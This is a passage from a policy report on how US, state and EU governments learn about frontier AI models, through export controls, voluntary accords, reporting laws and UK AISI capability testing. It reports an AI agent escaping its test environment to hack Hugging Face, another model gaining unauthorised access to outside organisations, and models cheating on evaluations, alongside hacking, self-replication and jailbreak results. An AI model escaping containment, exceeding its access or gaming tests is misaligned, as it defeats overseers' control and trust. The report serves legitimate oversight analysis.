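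By mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order contains a public outline, but outsiders lack the details they would need to predict the framework's effects, such as the score that makes a model "covered", how long testing usually takes, and what officials do if they dislike the result. A small developer could spend months on a model without knowing whether the government will expect to see it.

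Keeping the benchmarks secret may be justified, since an attacker might learn from them which skills worry the NSA. That reason does not apply to a timetable or a list of the agencies that receive results.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Two events in June 2026 show what can happen when the government dislikes a planned release. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs an export licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere, even one of its own employees, access to its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

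Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Kim (2026), citing Reuters in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, reports that the government said it worried Chinese or Russian military intelligence might exploit the models.

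The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged on, so it shut both models off for everybody. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, an unnamed official said the administration had sent the letter after trying and failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official expected the restriction to last until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps a few weeks. Commerce later let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement altogether, 18 days after imposing it.

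### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In the same month, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government approved. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, including at White House meetings with its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request was the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

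OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected a staggered release but not government approval of each customer. The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals or hostile states could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

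Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that CAISI then tested it while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The White House cleared the launch, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company called its restraint voluntary and wrote on its blog that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

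### Licensing in practice, or cooperation

Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system", and the events of June lend that description some support. For 18 days Anthropic needed government permission to serve foreigners and, because it could not separate them from its other customers, to serve the general public. OpenAI did not legally need permission, but for two weeks it could supply only customers the government had approved. It had also just seen what happened to a competitor that turned down a request to pause, so its agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

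The administration, however, promises in the order's opening section to work collaboratively with companies and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The order's last clause on models rules out mandatory licensing. On the administration's account, Commerce used an ordinary export law against a specific foreign threat, while the White House made a request that OpenAI accepted. Both restrictions were short, and officials lifted them once satisfied.

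Both accounts fit the known facts because they concern different things. A developer can apparently still decide whether to show officials a model early. Its freedom to release the model depends on officials not objecting strongly, and they had an export law available to use when Anthropic went ahead. In some ways companies have less protection than they would under a true licensing law, which would normally include published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic asked for something close to this. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

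These cases matter to a government trying to stay informed because they affect what developers will tell it next time. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials punished either company for withholding information. Anthropic lost the use of two models after declining to pause, and OpenAI lost two weeks after a month of briefings. So a company does better to cooperate with a request than to defy it. It might do better still if its model never worried anyone, which it could achieve by looking less hard for worrying results or describing them in milder terms. We don't know whether any developer has done this, and an outside government would have difficulty finding out.

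### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new term for AI. (Later statements list xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should have if they train and deploy frontier models. They should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that managers fix the problems.

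The accord creates no legal duty. The president called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It had no dates until December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House then published. The last column below is an inference about how much the government would learn from each commitment.

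| Deadline | Commitment | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Possibly who the auditor is |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls the company plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company shares the standards |
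| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | Little, unless the directors share their findings |

The auditors have no deadline. Their reports go to the board, and none of the published commitments requires a company to share them with officials. An audit could establish that a company's monitoring works as designed, but officials would still need a capability evaluation to learn whether the model can break into a power station. Wheeler (2026) objects in a Brookings commentary, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore choose an easy standard and pass an honest audit against it.

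The accord is still useful to a monitoring body. It covers biology and chemistry, which section 3 of the order omits, and it applies during training, before any release. If the companies keep their word, they will produce regular internal records of what their models can do, with an outsider's opinion of how reliable those records are. A government can request a document much more easily once it knows the document exists. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies with testing agreements announced by May, but it leaves out Microsoft, which was.

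*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. The state would learn more from such a body if its rules made members report to the government as well as to each other.

### Why companies hold back

A developer can sincerely support safety and still have good commercial reasons to tell the government less than it knows. The clearest reason is that a model looks worse than its competitors when its developer has looked for problems and disclosed them. Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Opus 4, described earlier, is the standard example. Anthropic had already taken the criticism by the time other people found the same behaviour in competing models, and its competitors could see that silence would harm them less than disclosure.

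Egan and colleagues expect this incentive to grow. A safety policy demands little of a developer while the dangers it describes are hypothetical. Once a model reaches one of the policy's thresholds, the developer has to pay for stronger safeguards or delay its product, and even a few weeks matter when competing with other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already added biosecurity protections to their latest models for this reason by late 2025. A competitor that finds nothing because it ran a weaker test avoids the expense.

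Legal advice can also discourage developers from cooperating. The developer whose lawyers warned it against joint risk assessments with the government had reason to fear regulation as well as liability. If a company never tests for a danger, an injured person has to show that it ought to have known, but if government testers have given the company a written report of the danger, the person can point to the report. The same report might persuade an agency that it needs new rules. Egan and colleagues heard about the warning second-hand, and it concerns a single unnamed company, so it does not show how common such advice is, but the reasoning would apply to any developer.

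Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It is little obstacle when one company tells the testing centre about its own model. The risk arises when several companies agree to act together, for example by holding back any model above a certain score until government testers have finished. Such an agreement might improve safety, but it also reduces competition, and customers or prosecutors could challenge it. Even the regular meetings on standards planned in the accord need some care, because companies that meet to discuss safety can end up discussing release dates or prices. An informal request from an official does not by itself exempt the companies. Congress can create exemptions, and section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence when they join certain agreements that the government supervises for national defence.

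Each of these problems has a different remedy. To protect candid developers, the testing centre could run the same test on every leading model and report the results together, so that no company is singled out for a flaw they all share. Addressing liability would require legislation. Egan and colleagues suggest that the White House science office explore liability protection as an incentive to share information. One version would stop plaintiffs from using a company's report to the government as evidence, while leaving the company responsible for any harm its model caused. This protection would have to be narrow, or companies could keep embarrassing facts out of court by reporting them. To address antitrust concerns, officials could hold the meetings themselves, with a written agenda and a lawyer present, and exclude any discussion of companies' release plans.

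Egan and colleagues also want stronger protection for employees who report dangers, and a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails. The plan would identify which existing powers the government could use and which new ones it would need from Congress. It would work best if officials decided in advance what counts as failure. They might choose an event such as a leading developer ending its agreement, or testers receiving the final model too late to finish their work on two releases in a row. Otherwise failure will be hard to recognise, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that has stopped sharing bad news from one that has none to share.

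## Requiring information by law

If the law requires every large developer to file the same document by the same date, officials can tell when a company has failed to report, even if they know nothing about its model. The requirement also applies equally to candid companies and their competitors. But a law takes much longer to change than an agreement, and developers have to supply only what its drafters thought to ask for.

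### The choices in a reporting law

Legislators first have to decide who must report. They have four main criteria to choose from, and most laws combine two or more.

- **Training compute.** Companies budget for compute in advance, so they can tell early whether the law applies, though it remains a rough guide to capability.
- **Revenue.** A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork. It also spares a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing.
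- **Capability.** This comes closest to what officials worry about. But somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and a developer can stay below the threshold by testing less thoroughly.
- **Designation.** An official names the models or companies that must report. This can bring in a dangerous model that was small and cheap to train, provided the official already knows about it.

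The law also has to specify what companies file and when. If companies only have to file when they release a model, officials will not learn about models used only inside the company. Requiring a filing at the start of training gives officials earlier notice, but no test results exist yet. A confidential filing can contain more than a published one, which competitors and criminals can read.

A daily fine is usually enough for late reports, because lateness is easy to prove. False reports are hard to prove because the evidence is inside the company, so the penalty for them has to be large enough to deter a company that expects not to be caught.

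### The federal duty of 2023

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created a reporting duty on 30 October 2023 that lasted about fifteen months. Companies training or planning to train a very large model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and what safety testers had found. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

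The order set interim thresholds until Commerce could write better ones. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because such models are much smaller. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so officials would have learned from the cluster reports who was able to train a covered model.

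A president needs a statute to compel private companies to report, and Biden used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government collect information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used that power to survey defence suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

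In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Trade groups and many Republicans argued that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for defence, and that the order stretched it to supervise the safety of a commercial product. Defenders replied that the Act defines national defence broadly, and that the order only required information. They had a good case for a single survey, since Commerce had often sent mandatory surveys to commercial firms, but a weaker one for a quarterly reporting duty with no end date, which looks more like regulation that Congress normally writes itself. No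 court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finalised the rule.

A later president can cancel a duty that rests only on an executive order. State legislators adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, however, so it outlasted the order.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 is the main American reporting law in force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final version is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but one chapter applies to general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for those with "systemic risk".

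| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Company threshold | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties | The same | None |
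| Published by the company | Safety framework; a report with each released model | The same | Summary of training data |
| Filed with officials | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally quarterly; serious incidents | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Notice of each model above the threshold; technical documents on request; serious incidents |
| Power to demand more | None in the Act | New reporting rules | Information, access to the model, source code |
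| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, a large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, responds to the danger and protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it also has to summarise its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years. Developers send the confidential filings to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles fires and earthquakes.

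The Attorney General can sue a large developer that misses a filing, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic facts about each model they release, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The maximum fine equals 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. In Europe, a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

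New York began with a tougher law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the original covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. The original also required a yearly independent third-party audit and required companies to give the state's homeland security division and Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of this with California's wording and dropped the audit.

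The law includes a few provisions that California's lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The statement does not cover what the models can do, but it gives officials a named contact. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings, charge its costs to the developers, and write rules that can require further reports. This rulemaking power may be the most useful part of the law, because the office can require new information without going back to the legislature.

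European law has a lower compute threshold than American law and requires more of providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documents on the model's design, training, data and energy use, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The 10,000-chip run described earlier, which uses 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, would pass the European threshold for systemic risk after 29 days but would never reach the American threshold.

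*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text of the Act as of July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will. *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies allocate compute well before training, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must keep a public list of the models that present systemic risk.

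*Article 91* lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the law, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model, appoint independent experts, and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. The California and New York laws give officials no comparable powers. But the European powers exist mainly to check compliance, so an official who wants to know about future models has to tie the request to a legal duty or a risk.

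Many companies use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having a safety framework and to sending the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of its release. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It is still bound by the Act and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

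The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office gained exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. The office can therefore ask about a chatbot and the model behind it in one letter, instead of leaving the chatbot to 27 national authorities.

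### The first months of European enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

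During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The Office then used its legal power to send them formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use.

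In extreme cases, the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This gives a small office time to build a case, but a fine imposed in 2031 would do little to help an official who needs an accurate answer now.

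Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the two incidents, probably in part because it excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion also matters for models that a company never sells.

### A model that stays inside the company

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris. On 1 February 2027 its board approves a training run on 50,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Training lasts 80 days, from 1 March to 19 May. Together the chips perform 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day, so the run passes the European threshold on 6 March and the American one on 27 April, and reaches a total of about 1.4 × 10^26. From 1 June the company's engineers in all three offices use the model to write code and run experiments, but it never goes on sale.

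California receives no notice in February or March, because SB 53 does not require developers to report a training run. It also receives no model report, because one is due only on deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party. (Lending it to an outside evaluator does not count.) The state would first learn of the model from the developer's summary of risks from internal use. If the developer files these summaries on the last day of each quarter, the new model could first appear in the 30 June summary, or in the 30 September one if the company finishes its assessment in July. The developer may also propose a slower schedule, as long as it is reasonable.

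New York would receive much the same summary at about the same time, because the model operates partly in the state. The state's office must agree to any slower schedule. The developer's disclosure statement, already on file, would identify the company and its owners but not the new model. If the office had by then written a rule requiring notice of large training runs, it could know about the model in February.

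When the European Commission would learn of the model depends on whether the Act covers it, which is legally unsettled. If it does, the developer must notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training starts, and include its estimate of the compute and how it made that estimate. The AI Office could then ask for documents and, if necessary, for access to the model. If the Act does not cover the model, the Commission might never learn of it.

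The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models "on the market" in the Union. The Commission's FAQ says this can include internal use, if the use is essential for providing a product to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. *Recital 97*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, exempts purely internal use that does neither, but says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding.

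*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers models used only inside a company, though it calls the question open. It reads the Act's exclusion for development as ending once a company puts a model to use, whether for customers or for its own staff. Apollo Research thinks the exception for models built and used solely for scientific research is narrow. A model that helps to engineer the company's next product would not qualify. This reading fits the purpose of the Act, because a dangerous model can do harm from inside a company. The developer's lawyers would answer that nothing has reached any market, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

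The lowest threshold and the strongest powers may therefore produce no information about this model, while the weaker American laws will produce at least a summary because they explicitly mention internal use. That summary may contain little detail. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice specifies what companies should disclose about such models.

### Federal proposals

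State officials could lose even these filings. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but Congress can override (pre-empt) them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Both states' laws also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York still requires copies.

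In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national requirements and, in exchange, pre-empt state laws on the same risks. The federal version would be stricter in some ways. Large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit, a requirement New York dropped, and assessors certified by the federal testing centre would periodically examine the models that companies use internally. The centre would also test the most capable models before release, but could not block them. Developers would have to publish the findings and say how they had responded.

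A single set of rules would benefit OpenAI, and also officials who want comparable reports. But the blueprint would make testing compulsory only once the centre has enough staff and expertise. If Congress pre-empted the state laws at the start and the centre took three years to get ready, the government could receive less information in the meantime than California does now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state filings in force until the federal ones begin.

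On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with larger penalties. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A filing 30 days late could bring a fine of $7.5 million, compared with $30,000 for a late disclosure statement in New York. On 29 September, the day company leaders signed the voluntary White House Accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory.

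### Burden, ageing thresholds and paper compliance

Hochul raised the concern about burden when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act. She wrote in her memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague duties are burdensome because a cautious company will file far more than anyone needs. But the final state laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a developer can satisfy the duty to report on a model with the document it already publishes at release. In Europe, a business that adapts another developer's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

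The more persuasive complaint is that a developer may have to report the same incident to officials in California, New York and the European Union, on different forms and by different deadlines. The engineers who write those reports are often also dealing with the incident. A shared form would remove much of this work without reducing what officials learn.

Fixed compute thresholds can become both too broad and too narrow as the technology changes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a fixed threshold to cover a growing number of ordinary models, including those of small firms that cannot afford to comply. He also points out that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which reached the frontier through further trial-and-error training of an existing model, without a giant new training run.

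Better methods can also bring a dangerous model below the reporting threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by three-quarters each year, which is close to the rate Ball cites. A capability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold. A company that copied the capability two years later might then not have to report it, even though the first company to reach it did.

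Ball would regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules would cover everything a frontier developer builds, including what it uses internally. He prefers private bodies to a central regulator as overseers. Regulating companies would suit a monitoring body, because it wants to know about the developer's work as a whole. But a law still needs a test of which companies count, and a newcomer with one remarkable model could fail to meet it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value.

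Existing laws partly follow that advice. California and New York count later rounds of training towards a model's total compute, which would cover some reasoning models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, although the legislature has to act on them. The EU can designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. This is the best way to deal with dangerous models trained with little compute, but it depends on officials finding out about the model by some means other than the threshold.

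The most serious objection is that companies can comply while officials learn very little. SB 53 holds a developer to a framework the developer wrote itself, so a company can choose an easy standard and honestly meet it, as it can with the audits under the White House Accord. Supporters answer that publication lets others compare weak frameworks with better ones, and that a company has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This helps with the public documents but not with the confidential summaries, which competitors and researchers never see.

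Exact questions would help more, and New York's office can write them into its rules. For example, it could ask every developer for the results of the same named tests and a description of how hard the testers tried. Even then, a penalty for false statements deters a company only if someone could discover that a statement is false. An official who has only the company's summary usually cannot, but employees sometimes can, as can government testers with access to the model.

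## Testing models inside government

Government testers who can run a model themselves do not have to rely on the developer's account of it. Their results can still mislead them, because a capable model can score low on a weak test.

### From a threat to a result

An evaluation starts by identifying a threat. Suppose officials worry that a criminal with little training could use a model to take over a hospital's network. Specialists break the attack into steps and work out which ones such a person cannot do today. If the criminal could easily buy a stolen password but would struggle to get from one infected laptop to the patient records, the test should concentrate on moving between machines.

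The testers then build tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual methods. The simplest is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer considers safe. This can miss a new kind of skill. For example, a model with ordinary exam scores may still help a novice in the laboratory if it can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. A more direct method is to test the model on the step that experts believe is holding attackers back. Testers can also simulate most of the attack, for example by giving novices a long laboratory exercise and comparing how many succeed with and without the model.

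UK AISI first tested models' hacking skills with adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. As Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), these puzzles were too simple and left out most of the monitoring that real defenders do. The institute moved on to cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through over many steps.

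A model's score is hard to interpret until people have tried the same task. Experts who answered UK AISI's open-ended questions scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that scores 55% in either subject has done better than they did. The comparison depends on who counts as an expert, and the institute accepted professionals with, for instance, four years in biosecurity policy, as well as laboratory scientists.

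Once testers have access to a model, they try to get the best performance out of it. In one experiment, UK AISI's staff spent two weeks improving a model's instructions and tools for hacking. Its success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and their best set-up solved a quarter of the tasks with about 13% of the tokens an unimproved one needed. Testers then run the model several times on each task, because it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

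A computer can grade a hacking test by checking whether the model found the hidden text, but a model's laboratory instructions are harder to grade. UK AISI has other AI models mark them out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It has also confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the instructions work. Automatic grading can also reward cheating, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read what the model did, since a model that finds the answer by chance has not shown that it can carry out the attack.

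The final report should let a reader distinguish "the model cannot do this" from "the model did not do this in ten attempts with these tools". It therefore has to give the model's exact version, the state of its safeguards, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and any faults in the test. It may have to leave out the tasks, as UK AISI does for its riskiest ones. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings inform its work with developers, national security partners and foreign governments.

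### Levels of access and secret knowledge

What testers can conclude depends on how much of the model the developer lets them use.

| Access | What testers can do | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Try the product as a customer would, and try to get past its safeguards | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Safeguards off | Measure the ability behind the refusals and filters | Why the model failed, if it did |
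| Reasoning visible | Read the model's working and see where it went wrong | Whether the written reasoning is what drove its behaviour |
| Weights | Retrain the model, study its internal activity and run it on government computers | What attackers with better methods could add |

Turning safeguards off can take two steps. A developer can switch off filters outside the model that check requests, but refusals trained into the model remain, so testers may need a different version. A model's visible reasoning can help testers find broken tests. If a model writes for six hours that a server is not responding, the testers should check the server before they report that the model cannot hack.

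Having a model's weights gives testers the most freedom and lets them ask it questions that the developer never sees. But the government then needs enough computing hardware to run the model, and has to protect the weights from foreign spies. For most hacking tests, access to the model with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible is enough.

Most tests require no secret information, because civilian experts know how to build a company network or troubleshoot work on viruses. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Only someone who knows how a warhead works can tell whether a model's answer about one is correct, and the question itself may reveal secret information. The same applies to chemical and biological questions whose answers come from old weapons programmes, and to cyber tests that use software flaws known only to an intelligence agency. For all of these tests, the government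 needs staff with security clearance and a secure place to run the model.

UK AISI works with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Testers without clearance can use public questions on related subjects, and the Frontier Model Forum lists one such benchmark. A low score is somewhat reassuring, since a model that cannot answer the public questions will probably struggle with the secret ones, but a high score does not show whether the model can answer the secret ones too.

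### The Trends Report of December 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. It uses automatically graded questions, simulated networks, specialists' attempts to defeat safeguards, and trials with volunteers. It mostly gives trends instead of scores for named models, and its figures are now a year old.

| Subject | Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
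|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tasks for an apprentice with under a year's experience | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
| Software | Tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Biology | Open-ended questions | 40% below the experts' score, 2022 | 60% above it |
| Self-replication | Simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60% |
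| Safeguards | Expert time needed to find a jailbreak that works on many requests about biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%. A score 60% higher than that is about 61% of the available marks, so the best model still missed more than a third of them.

The most useful result for a health ministry comes from a trial in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of one to four), it would mean that about 54% of the model group did. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. The institute adds that novices have succeeded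 at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more did better, but this may be because careful people both ask more questions and do better laboratory work.

UK AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in every system it tested. How well a system resisted them depended mostly on how much work its developer had put into the defences. More capable models were hardly any safer, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Defences were usually much stronger against biological requests than against other kinds.

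The report is most out of date on hacking. It describes a cyber range with nine flags, where models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three but seldom the next two.

### The cyber ranges of 2026

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that the institute estimates would take human professionals 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview took over the entire network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

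Other results followed within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice in ten attempts but failed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved both in May.

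| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| April–May | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

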